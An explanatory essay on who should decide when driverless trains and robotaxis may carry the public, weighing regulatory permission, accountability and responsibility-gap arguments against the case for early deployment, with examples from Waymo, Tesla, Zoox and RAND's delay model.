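# Human control of AI in public infrastructure: who decides when autonomous transit may run

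## What is being decided, and who could decide it

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle, within set limits, without a human driving it. On a road vehicle, the hardware is sensors (cameras, radar and usually lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses) and the computers that process their signals. Many times a second, the software locates the vehicle, detects nearby people and objects, predicts where they will move, chooses a path, and steers and brakes to follow it. A robotaxi is a taxi that runs on such a system, usually with nobody in the driver's seat. Companies now sell robotaxi rides in American and Chinese cities and in Dubai, and at least sixty cities have metro lines on which the trains need no staff. Before each of these services opened, somebody decided that it could carry the public in that place under those conditions. Companies,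 regulators, city governments and residents disagree about who should make this decision, called a deployment decision.

Operating limits are the places, speeds, weather and hours in which a system may run. Engineers call them the "operational design domain". They are set partly by the makers, who design for certain conditions, and partly by authorities, who can permit less than the makers want. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had let its cars use freeways in five of its 13 American operating areas. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that California imposed a ban on freeway driving in November 2026, and that Waymo then stopped it nationwide. The state's ban applied only within California, so the decision to remove freeways from the operating limits in Phoenix, Miami and Austin was the company's.

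### Closed track and open street

Driverless trains are much older than robotaxis (Kobe, in Japan, opened the first line in 1981), and their task is simpler. A train cannot steer, and on a modern automated metro the signaling system tracks every train and sets how far and how fast each one may go. *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a statistical brief from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), counts a railway as a metro only if it has an exclusive right-of-way, so no cars, bicycles or pedestrians cross its path. Many lines also have doors along the platform edge, so passengers cannot reach the track without getting past a barrier. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, by the metro operator RATP Dev, credits the safety of these lines to continuous speed control and platform protection. The explanation is sensible, although RATP Dev earns money from such lines.

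The rail industry calls running trains with no staff on board unattended train operation, or Grade of Automation 4. The grade describes what a line can do. Hong Kong's South Island line has this grade, but every train still carries an attendant.

A robotaxi runs on open streets among cyclists, double-parked vans and police officers waving traffic through red lights, and nobody can list in advance everything it will meet. It also exposes people to risk who never chose to ride in it. And its territory can grow without new construction. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that the area Waymo reports on to its California regulator grew from 1,796 census tracts in five counties to 6,298 tracts in 18 counties in a single data release, after the regulator approved an expansion in August 2026. Hubbard treats the jump as a statement of intent,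 since Waymo said it would move into the new territory gradually. Still, extending a metro into 13 new counties would take a decade and a great deal of money, and the public would have years to object.

### Three questions inside "human control"

People who ask for human control of these vehicles may be concerned with who operates them from moment to moment, who permits the service, or who is responsible for any harm.

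In a Waymo in San Francisco, the first question is who controls the car during a ride. Software does the driving, and when the car meets a situation it cannot resolve, staff elsewhere can guide it without steering it, which is called remote assistance. According to Hubbard's figures, this happened 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, about four times per hundred rides. The second question is who allows the car to carry paying passengers, and two state agencies do this by issuing permits. The third question is who is held responsible if the car injures a cyclist, including who pays, who loses a permit and whether anyone is prosecuted.

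Who can take control of a vehicle, who permits it to run and who is blamed when it fails are separate questions. In December 2016 Uber ran self-driving test cars in San Francisco without the state's testing permit, though people sat at the wheel ready to take over. After two red-light violations, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the cars off the road. Uber blamed and suspended the employees at the wheel, who had the least say in whether the cars ran. An unattended metro is nearly the reverse, since nobody aboard drives but a public authority has approved the line.

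Permission can also cover services with different levels of human supervision inside the vehicle. Great Britain opened applications in May 2026 for a pilot scheme for self-driving taxis and buses. In the government's announcement, *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026), the London company Wayve describes its planned service as "supervised", which suggests a safety driver, a trained person on board who must take over if the system fails. In the same announcement, Waymo offers a "fully autonomous" service. Both services would need approval from the same authorities.

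### Evidence and permission

Suppose a company builds a driverless bus and runs it empty around a city route 50,000 times. The logs are complete and accurate, and they show no collisions, emergency stops or calls for help. May the bus now carry passengers?

An engineer can learn a good deal from those logs. The bus can complete the route. It has coped with whatever traffic, light and rain came along during the trial. If serious trouble struck even once in every thousand trips, a clean run of 50,000 would be next to impossible, so under those conditions trouble must be rarer than that. (For far rarer events, such as deaths, 50,000 trips is thin evidence.)

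The company now wants to carry passengers, which it has not yet done. Standing passengers can fall when a bus brakes hard, and people faint or catch bags in the door. Nobody in a wheelchair has boarded, so the log contains nothing about the ramp. If the trial ran from March to October, it included no driving on ice. And if the company updated the software after trip 48,000, the version it wants to put into service has made only 2,000 of the 50,000 trips.

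Even if more testing closed all of these gaps, someone would still have to decide whether the bus may run. They would have to settle how much risk is acceptable on this route, and whether to compare it with the risk from a bus with a human driver, the cars that people would otherwise take, or no service at all. They would also have to weigh the interests of a nurse who gains a bus home at four in the morning against those of a cyclist who gains nothing and must share the lane with it. Two cities could study the same logs, agree on every number and still decide differently without either making a mistake.

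Whoever permits the bus to run must also have the standing to do so. A teenager who has driven for years on her uncle's farm without an accident has excellent evidence that she can drive, but she still needs a license from an authority, which can later restrict or revoke it. Conversely, if a transport agency licensed the bus without opening the logs, the decision would be reckless, but the license would still be valid.

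So a safety record doesn't by itself give a company the right to operate, and neither does a good safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Someone with the authority to do so must also give permission. That may be easy to arrange. A legislature could pass a law allowing any bus with 50,000 clean trips to enter service, and then the logs would be enough. But the permission would still come from the legislature, which would have granted it in advance to buses it had never seen.

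### Who could say yes

The maker always decides first, since a service does not start until the company thinks its system is ready. Waymo (2026) describes a formal safety review its driving system goes through before deployment on public roads, and the company has published the acceptance criteria. Nobody seriously disputes that a maker should review its own system, but people disagree about whether the maker's approval should be enough.

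A national or state regulator is the most familiar second decider, and it can stop a service it once allowed. China suspended its authorization of robotaxis for several months after incidents in Wuhan involving about a hundred vehicles, and restored it in July 2026, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). A city could hold a veto because it runs the streets and the fire engines that a stalled car blocks. Voters could decide through the legislators they elect or, in some places, by a direct ballot. Courts mostly act later, when someone brings a case. They can award damages, hear challenges to permits, and order a service to stop.

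In the United States, the federal government regulates the vehicle and the states regulate its use. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets vehicle standards, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. States decide whether and how driverless vehicles may operate, and by the end of 2024 about half had passed laws on the subject. California is among the stricter states. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits to put the vehicles on the road, and its Public Utilities Commission issues permits to carry passengers. Many other states require less and bar their cities from adding rules. In 2017 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from setting performance standards, but the companion bill failed in the Senate. Under Great Britain's pilot scheme, each service needs approval from central government, which checks its safety and cybersecurity, and consent from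 the local transport authority, such as Transport for London. Britain is still preparing its permanent rules. Under the European Union's system of type approval, a national authority checks a vehicle model against common EU rules, and its approval holds in every member state. National governments still decide where and how such vehicles may run in service.

London's transport authority can keep a robotaxi service out by withholding consent, while San Francisco's officials have to persuade the state to refuse it.

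### The scale in late 2026

The published figures for driverless metros are somewhat out of date. UITP counted 2,279 km of unattended lines in 60 cities at the end of 2023, or 11 percent of the world's metro length, up from 13 cities in 2000. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* reports a lower number for the same year, 1,686 km or 9 percent, from a study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger. Those figures imply a world network of roughly 18,700 km, a length UITP's own totals passed during 2022, so older data may account for part of the gap. RATP Dev's 2026 study gives "exceeding 2,300 km", but its source dates from February 2024. Riyadh has since opened 176 km, and Wuhan, Kuala Lumpur and Xiamen all opened driverless lines during 2026. By UITP's counting method, the total is now above 2,450 km.

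The newest robotaxi numbers are only weeks old, though most come from the companies. Waymo operated in 15 American cities at the end of October and provided 15 million rides during 2025, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). (The count of 13 operating areas probably differs because one area can include more than one city.) In May, Waymo reported more than 500,000 rides a week nationally. Data that Waymo must file with California show 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October and aims to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), which relies on unnamed sources quoted by the news site Semafor.

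Unattended trains still carry far more people than Waymo does. Metros of all kinds carried 58 billion passengers in 2023. If the unattended lines carried passengers in proportion to their length, which is a crude assumption, they carried about 6 billion. That is more than two hundred times what Waymo would carry in a year at its May rate.

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, is harder to size up because Baidu's latest results give distances but not the number of rides. According to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a report on those results, the service had reached 30 cities by October 2026 and had driven more than 390 million km autonomously. The 30 cities appear to include some where the cars are only being tested, since the report also describes tests in London and on Hong Kong's airport island. In the third quarter, Apollo Go drove about 34 million km worldwide.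 Waymo drove 33.3 million miles (nearly 54 million km) in California alone, almost half of it without a rider.

More deployment decisions are coming. Waymo lists another 15 American cities as "up next" and is preparing to open in Tokyo and London. In London it will need consent from both Transport for London and the government.

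## The arguments for keeping the decision with accountable people

Accountable people must explain a decision to those it affects, and they stand to lose something, such as an office, a job or a lawsuit, if they decide badly. The five arguments for leaving deployment decisions with them concern consent, impartiality, responsibility, faults that a whole fleet shares, and value judgments. Most of these arguments favor a public authority with the power to stop a service, and none requires a person at the wheel.

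### Consent on a shared street

A driverless bus affects people who did not choose to board it, such as the cyclists it overtakes. The most developed argument from this fact is in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015), which treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. Van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to judge its risks and benefits, and automated vehicles are among his opening examples. Simulations and field tests reduce this uncertainty but do not remove it, so the first years of service are partly a test on people nearby. Researchers need permission to experiment on people, so if a new bus service is an experiment, somebody must give permission on behalf of the people in the street.

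Van de Poel gives three reasons why informed consent, which Martin and Schinzinger proposed in an engineering ethics textbook, won't work. Nobody can list everyone a bus might hit. Even if somebody could, each person listed would have a veto, however much everyone else stood to gain. With a new technology, the information a sensible person would want before agreeing may not exist yet. He concludes that approval should come from "democratically legitimized bodies". Since a majority might sacrifice a few people for its own benefit, he adds safeguards for individuals. The people exposed should know about the experiment, have some influence over how it runs and when it stops, and be able to withdraw. Vulnerable people should get extra protection, and irreversible harm should be compensated. The full framework has sixteen conditions, and he allows weightier moral reasons to override any of them.

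Bystanders on a street cannot easily withdraw. A passenger who distrusts the bus can take another one, but a cyclist can withdraw only by staying off the road. The other safeguards therefore matter more for bystanders. An authority might keep the bus away from a school during its first year, or give cyclists a formal way to demand changes.

Ordinary traffic poses a harder problem for the argument. A man who buys a pickup truck adds to the risk on his street without asking his neighbors. He does drive under licensing and traffic laws that a legislature passed, and people have a century's experience of what trucks do. The driverless bus differs mostly in its novelty, which fades. Van de Poel accepts this, and says that the experience needed depends on the effect in question. After fifty years, nuclear power was no longer experimental in some respects, but the storage of its waste still was.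 By the same reasoning, an unattended metro of a proven design is hardly an experiment. A robotaxi service might no longer be experimental with regard to collisions on dry roads, but still be so with regard to driving in snow or the effect of thousands of extra cars on bus ridership.

The argument also leaves open what form permission takes. A legislature is a democratically legitimized body, so it can give its approval by voting for self-certification, under which makers declare that their own products meet the standards. Van de Poel's framework would still require somebody to monitor the results and be able to stop the experiment.

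### Judging one's own case

James Madison wrote in *Federalist No. 10* (1787) that nobody may judge his own cause, because his interest would bias his judgment. A company that has spent billions on a driving system gains if the system is allowed to run. Even honest people tend to favor the answer that benefits them, so somebody without a stake should decide. Uber may have been sincere in 2016 when it judged that its San Francisco test cars needed no state permit, but it also benefited from that conclusion.

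Medicine applies the principle through ethics committees, which review a trial before it starts. Van de Poel treats this kind of review as a matter of fair procedure and includes it under approval by a democratic body. But a democratic body may not be impartial. A city that owns its metro, for example, may badly want a new driverless line open before the next election. The principle therefore applies to public owners as well as private ones, and it supports separating whoever runs a service from whoever approves it.

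An official can rely on the maker's engineers for evidence and still make the decision, even though they understand the system far better than someone who has had the file for a month. A judge in a patent case also knows less than the parties, but she hears their evidence and decides the case herself.

Driving software that assessed its own fitness would have no financial interest in the result, but the assessment could share the blind spots of the driving. Suppose a bus fails to detect the low trailers in which some cyclists tow their children. If it passed within a hand's breadth of one, its log would show an uneventful trip. A count of near misses based on that log would be lowest where the bus was most dangerous. Correcting the count requires a measurement without the same flaw, which could come from roadside cameras, cyclists' complaints or a second machine of a different design. This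 argument therefore supports making the reviewer independent of the system under review, but it does not show that the reviewer has to be human.

### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument about blame comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. It runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and having a real choice.
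2. When a machine learns, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do, so neither has enough control.
3. Learning machines will therefore do harm for which it is fair to hold nobody responsible.

Matthias's argument depends mainly on the claim that people cannot fully predict what a learning machine will do. An engineer can read an ordinary program line by line and find the mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers that nobody can read that way, so the engineer can only feed it test cases and see what it does. If it keeps learning by trial and error while in service, errors are part of how it works. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator has changed its own settings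 since delivery. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, and concluded that people must find a way to deal with the responsibility gap in both morality and law.

To become an argument about deployment decisions, that needs the further premise that people can still answer for the choice to use a machine even where they cannot fairly answer for each thing it does. Matthias touches on this in his footnotes, where he grants that a manufacturer might answer for selling the elevators without proper warning, and that a society may adopt a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. He sets the manufacturer's case aside as a different point, but it is the main point for public transit.

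His reasoning also fits a driverless bus less well than it fits the elevator. If the maker trains the software beforehand, tests it and keeps it fixed until the next update, the company knows which version was running when the bus hit the lamppost and can run that version again. Nobody can foresee every maneuver, but engineers can estimate how often things go wrong. Matthias dismissed such statistical knowledge because a rate guarantees nothing about a single case. That may be a good objection when assigning blame for one crash, but it is a poor reason to disregard the estimates when deciding whether to authorize a service. An official who approves a service expecting it to injure about two people a year has made a choice she can fairly answer for.

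### Tracking and tracing on a driverless bus

Campaigners and diplomats first used the phrase "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned it into two conditions and suggested applying them to automated driving. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons in a wide range of circumstances. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects.

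Suppose a driverless bus is two minutes late at a stop outside a school. An elderly man is halfway up the ramp, and a child is running toward the road after a ball. Any decent driver would wait. The bus satisfies the tracking condition if it also waits, and if it would have left had the ramp been clear and the child been behind a fence.

An autonomous bus must also yield to people because it recognizes them as people. Researchers have described an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. Similarly, if people in a bus's training data nearly always crossed at marked crossings, the bus might learn to slow for the painted stripes. It could do well for months, with a log just like that of a bus that recognized people, and then fail to slow for a child in the middle of the block. Engineers can make this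 requirement easier to meet by simplifying the surroundings. For example, a metro with platform doors almost never encounters a child on the track.

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons should count. A bus that squeezes past cyclists because a manager wants faster trips responds to human reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and treat human control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system.

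To illustrate tracing, suppose an engineer at the maker knows that low winter sun dazzles the cameras, and assumes the transit agency accounts for this when planning routes. The agency's operations manager knows the public will hold her responsible for the route, and assumes the cameras work in any light. Neither of them has both the knowledge and the responsibility, so when the bus drives into the sun on a December afternoon, nobody is in control of it in the required sense. In a well-run deployment decision, the engineer would tell the manager about the sun, and she would either bar the bus from that road late in the day or accept the risk in her own name.

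This account of control does not require a safety driver. It holds that people can exercise control from far away and long in advance, and that a person on board who only presses a button when a light comes on does not have control. People are also bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. But the account does not require a public official either, since a company's safety director could meet the tracing condition.

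### Philosophers who deny the gap

Several philosophers think Matthias's gap does not exist. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that the idea contradicts itself. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and there can be no reason to do what is impossible. So whenever blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame somebody. They suspect that people who see gaps are overlooking two simpler explanations. Some harm is nobody's fault, as when a careful driver crashes because the sun is in her eyes. In other cases, the blame falls indirectly on engineers whose negligence long before the crash made it likely.

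The logical argument that blame cannot be fitting when there is nobody to blame settles less than it seems to, and it offers little to parents whose child has died under a bus. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks replace the responsibility gap with a more useful idea, the "control gap". They say a machine has one when its actual control falls short of the moral control it ought to have or imitate, so that it exposes others to unacceptable risk. The people who make the machine's use possible have a duty to close that gap, including regulators, who are responsible for whether and where it may run. The case for public permission therefore does not depend on there being a responsibility gap, since two of the firmest critics of that idea still give regulators the job of setting operating limits.

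Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the problem is too much responsibility. In his view, people owe an explanation for a harm if they helped cause it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. A truck driver who kills a child through bad luck, for example, cannot tell the parents that it has nothing to do with him. By this test, programmers, testers, compliance officers, executives and perhaps the user all owe an explanation after an automated vehicle crashes. That is too many people to call to account, and any choice among them would be arbitrary. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, raises a similar worry about cases where many people contribute without clearly working together. To avoid an arbitrary choice, Kiener suggests that a person can declare that they take responsibility,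 which lets others hold them answerable without injustice. A permit could make this routine by naming the answerable party before the first trip.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility that can be missing: blame, moral accountability, public accountability and the active responsibility of people to prevent harm. Public accountability is the one most at stake in a deployment decision. Suppose residents ask their council why it approved a bus, and the council replies that the supplier's assessment software returned a pass. Even if everyone agrees on who would pay for a crash, the council has given the residents no reasons they could dispute.

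Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, takes the more unusual view that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because leaving a choice to a machine can spare people a heavy burden when every option wrongs somebody. This argument has some appeal when a vehicle must swerve within half a second. But deployment decisions take months, and the officials who make them have time to hear from the people who would bear the risk and are employed to carry the burden of choosing.

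### One fault, a whole fleet

Vehicles that run the same software share its faults, so one unusual condition can make many of them fail at once, whereas human drivers make mistakes one at a time. The company running the fleet may be slow to notice or reluctant to act, since stopping costs it money. So somebody outside the company must be able to stop the fleet.

Two fleets with the same average number of stalls can have very different worst days. Suppose 4,000 drivers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance on any given day of stalling across a junction. If their mistakes are independent, the city sees about four stalls a day, and a day with more than 15 comes less than once in five centuries. If 4,000 automated cars instead all stall together on one day in a thousand, the average is still four a day, but roughly every three years all 4,000 block junctions at once and fire engines cannot get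 through. Real fleets fall between these extremes, because the cars are on different streets in different conditions. The Wuhan incidents involved about a hundred vehicles.

The argument supports expanding the fleet in stages as well as having the power to stop it. A fleet of 200 vehicles cannot block 4,000 junctions, however badly its software fails. Van de Poel's conditions include containing the risk, scaling up deliberately to avoid large-scale harm, and avoiding arrangements that are hard to reverse.

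Shared software also has an advantage, since one correction can repair every vehicle overnight, far faster than anyone could retrain 4,000 drivers. The company can often stop its fleet faster than any official can, and it sometimes does more than the law requires, as Waymo did when it withdrew its cars from freeways nationwide. An outside power to stop the fleet is for cases where the company disagrees or cannot see the harm. A fire chief, for example, may know about a blocked fire engine before the company does. Regulators already use a comparable power over ordinary cars when they order recalls of models that share a defective part.

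Stopping vehicles can itself do harm. If 4,000 cars halted where they were, they would cause the jam the order was meant to prevent, and a metro that stops suddenly can leave people in tunnels. A sensible stopping power would let the authority tell vehicles to finish their trips and park, or withdraw permission for one road type or one kind of weather. Safety drivers could move stalled cars out of the way, but each would see only their own car's stall, and the decision should rest with someone who can see all of them.

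### How safe, and for whom

Suppose a city's buses, with human drivers, injure seven passengers and three cyclists a year. Engineers show beyond doubt that driverless buses would injure two passengers and six cyclists. Total injuries would fall from ten to eight, but injuries to cyclists would double. Are the driverless buses safe enough?

More testing can't settle when autonomous transit may run, because the test results are already beyond doubt. The decision is a value judgment made on behalf of others. The people who must live with it should be able to question and replace whoever makes it, so it belongs with someone accountable to them.

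Engineers make value judgments even before the numbers are final. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence a scientist should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. We rightly want stronger proof that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. An engineer who reports that a bus is "proven safe" at 95 percent confidence has chosen a tolerance for error, perhaps only out of habit, and on a bus route that is a choice about how much risk other people will bear.

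Transport departments already put a money value on preventing a death, so calculation can settle much of the question and save officials from arguing about first principles for every bus. But a public authority chose that value, and the calculation gets its legitimacy from that decision. A single value per life also can't resolve the case of the cyclists, because it counts a shift of injuries from one group to another as no change.

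This argument supports public control over how much risk is acceptable and who bears it, but it doesn't justify officials overruling engineers on how often the bus crashes.

### Machines that judge better, and authorities that err

If a computer model predicted the effects of new transit services more accurately than any regulator, officials who ignored it would be risking people's lives. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, van de Poel and Sand summarize the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's view that handing work to a machine can also increase human control. For example, a metro controller can direct automated trains more precisely than trains with human drivers.

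On matters of fact, the objection is right, and an authority should use the best predictor it can find. But predicting what residents would decide after careful thought is a poor substitute for asking them, though a bolder version of the objection holds that it would make asking unnecessary. A surgeon who is certain that a patient would accept an operation still has to ask if the patient is awake. The comparison is weaker for a city, because most residents never give individual consent to anything the city does. A council could reasonably let software approve small changes, such as an extra hour of evening service, within limits it had set. The council would still be making the decisions as long as it understood those limits, answered for them and could take the power back.

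Public bodies can also be slow, badly informed or too friendly with the industry they oversee. These failings justify requiring published reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal, but they don't justify giving the decision to the company, which also makes mistakes and which residents cannot vote out. A harder problem is that accountability can distort judgment. An official who approves a service that then kills somebody will face an inquiry, but one whose delay leaves more dangerous human drivers on the road for another two years probably won't, because nobody can identify which deaths an earlier approval would have prevented. Requiring officials to defend a refusal as fully as an approval would correct part of that bias.

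## The case for deploying early and letting the company answer for results

The case for deploying early starts with the people who die on the roads while officials deliberate. Human drivers get drunk, look at their phones and fall asleep, and more than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Mark Rosekind, who then ran the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), told a symposium that year: "We can't stand idly by while we wait for the perfect." People who agree with him think a driverless car should only have to be safer than the drivers it replaces. They give deaths that occur during each extra month of review the same weight as deaths caused by a software fault.

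That is an argument for speed. A second argument is that the company should decide when its system may run, because its engineers know the system better than any official can and the company pays if they are wrong. Injured people sue it, insurers raise its premiums, and NHTSA can order it to recall and repair its cars. Someone could accept the first argument but reject the second, and ask only for a faster regulator.

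### What the RAND model compares

The best-known estimates of the lives lost by delaying driverless cars come from RAND, a nonprofit research organization. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared letting the public use the cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), they compared these rules across 500 possible futures, and early introduction saved more lives in most of them over the short term and in all of them over the long term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the gain from the 10 percent rule at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

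The model starts with the road deaths expected each year without driverless cars, assigns a growing share of the miles to driverless cars with their own improving death rate, and recalculates the deaths. The user supplies everything else, including how fast people switch, how safe the cars are at first and later, whether older cars can receive upgrades, and whether people travel more once they don't have to drive. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, state explicitly that the model predicts none of these things.

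RAND illustrates the result with two scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10 percent safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90 percent safer by 2035, and cover 80 percent of American miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators wait for nearly perfect cars, which go on sale in 2040 and cover 80 percent of miles after 30 years. These save 580,000 lives by 2070, which is 520,000 fewer.

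Part of the reasoning is that autonomous cars improve with driving experience, so keeping them off the road keeps them dangerous for longer. That argument was more persuasive in 2017, when developers had small test fleets with safety drivers. Waymo now drives tens of millions of miles a quarter under California's permits, so those permits have hardly limited its experience. At the time of the RAND study, Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles. RAND disclosed this and says that neither he nor his employers influenced the work. Anyone can change the model's inputs, so examining them is a better way to find problems than focusing on this connection.

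### What one year's delay costs

Suppose human drivers would kill 37,000 people a year for the next 40 years. Driverless cars cover 2 percent of all miles in the first year, and their share grows by 2 percentage points a year until it reaches 80 percent. They begin 10 percent safer than human drivers, improve steadily until they are 90 percent safer in year 16, and stay at that level. This is roughly RAND's first future, but without the growth in travel.

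The number of lives saved in a year is 37,000 × the driverless share of miles × the safety advantage. That is 37,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 74 in year 1 and 37,000 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 26,640 in year 40.

Now suppose a regulator delays the start by a year. The cost depends on what else runs late as a result.

| After the delay | Extra deaths by the end of year 40 |
|---|---|
| Use and safety both catch up at once | 74 |
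| Use catches up, but safety improves a year late | about 5,400 |
| Safety improves on time, but use runs a year late | about 21,900 |
| Use and safety both run a year late | 26,640 |

The last figure equals the number of lives saved in year 40, because a one-year delay pushes that year, the best one, outside the period. A one-year delay therefore leads to either 74 more deaths or 360 times as many. Most of the difference comes from assuming that adoption of the cars stays a year behind for decades.

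That may be about right for privately owned cars, since people replace a car only when the old one wears out, but it fits robotaxis less well. Waymo is expanding its fleet quickly, so if a city admitted the company a year late, Waymo could arrive with more cars than it would have had a year earlier.

By the same arithmetic, a regulator should now release cars that are more dangerous than human drivers rather than wait a year for safer ones, a conclusion few supporters would welcome. If the cars start out 10 percent more dangerous than human drivers and become 90 percent safer by year 16, they cause about 120 extra deaths in their first two years but save about 513,000 lives over 40 years. The cars that start out safer would save about 519,000 if released now, but only 493,000 if they and every later improvement came a year late. Most people would balk at releasing the more dangerous cars,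 and their objection relies on a moral limit on what we may do to people in those first two years, which a forecast of total deaths does not include.

Kalra herself thought the right threshold for selling the cars probably lay somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. She warned that a backlash after one bad crash "could grind the industry to a halt". The table gives her worry some support, because its results are most sensitive to the assumption about public use. A scandal that deterred people from using the cars for two years would lead to more deaths than a one-year review that prevented it.

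The delay argument is weaker still for public transit. Buses with professional drivers are already far safer for their passengers than private cars, so replacing the driver with software can't save many passengers' lives. A robotaxi that draws passengers off a bus might save nobody. Almost half of Waymo's miles in California carry no rider, and those empty miles add traffic that people driving their own cars would not have created. The argument is strongest when a robotaxi replaces a tired person driving home. Waymo's published crash rates, which are well below those of human drivers, support that case better than the evidence RAND had in 2017.

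### Why the company should decide

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. This works rather badly with human drivers. A driver who runs a red light may have little insurance, and suing him does nothing to improve other drivers. A robotaxi company pays for every crash its software causes, can usually afford to, and can fix the software across its whole fleet. Liability might therefore be more effective at preventing crashes by driverless cars than by human drivers.

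Supporters add that permits go out of date. For example, an official might approve software in March that the company replaces by June. If a cyclist is later injured and the case goes to court, the court examines the version that was running at the time of the accident.

### Certifying your own car

American vehicle law has worked on a similar principle since the 1960s. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal official has to approve a new model before it goes on sale. NHTSA investigates if a certified vehicle appears not to meet the agency's safety standards, as Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) describes.

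The standards cover the vehicle, including its brakes, lamps, mirrors and crash protection, but not how well software drives it. NHTSA acknowledged in a ruling, quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), that "there are no performance requirements" for a system that replaces the human driver. A maker must therefore certify that its car can stop within a certain distance, but no federal standard covers whether the car will detect a cyclist and brake. Waymo's cars have steering wheels and pedals, so they can meet the vehicle standards in the ordinary way. The federal government's main power over how they drive is to order a recall once it finds a defect.

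Tesla has pushed self-certification further than anyone else. Its Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. On September 3, 2026, Tesla began paid service with a few of them in Austin, having certified that they met every applicable federal standard. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, involving an estimated 1,000 vehicles (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). One standard requires a foot control for the brakes. Tesla will probably argue that rules written for human drivers don't apply to a car without one, according to Lambert's *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (2026).

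On September 10 the agency sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until October 30. It met that deadline, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of its reply was one sentence declaring the entire file confidential.

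Companies do have real secrets, and NHTSA can read the answers even if nobody else can. But a company can't be made to answer for its results unless other people can examine them. An insurer setting a premium, or a lawyer deciding whether to take an injured cyclist's case, learns nothing from that sentence. A lawsuit could force Tesla to disclose more, but usually only after somebody has been hurt.

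### Zoox asks first

Amazon-owned Zoox also builds a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. It tried Tesla's route earlier, self-certifying its cars in 2022, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. NHTSA disagreed with the certification. In a letter to the agency, Zoox maintained that it had certified the cars in good faith, but recognized that NHTSA considered certain human controls and mirrors required. The agency let Zoox run the cars as a demonstration, under conditions listed in its own letter, including that Zoox could not charge for rides.

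In August 2025 Zoox applied for a temporary exemption to deploy vehicles that do not meet certain standards, and NHTSA asked for public comments. In *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that approval would speed up deployment and help keep the United States in the lead. The agency announced its approval on July 30, 2026. It waived parts of eight standards for two years and allowed up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox still needed state and local approval before it could charge for rides (Associated Press, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026). The company said it would start charging in Las Vegas on August 10.

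Asking for permission had taken about eleven months. If Zoox had run all 2,500 cars for a full year, at 50,000 miles each, they would have covered 125 million miles. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven on American roads, so even flawless cars would have prevented only one or two deaths. Zoox actually had a fleet of 105, and it kept gathering experience because its demonstration permit let it give free rides throughout. Any large harm from those eleven months would have to come from delaying everything that follows, as in the last row of the table.

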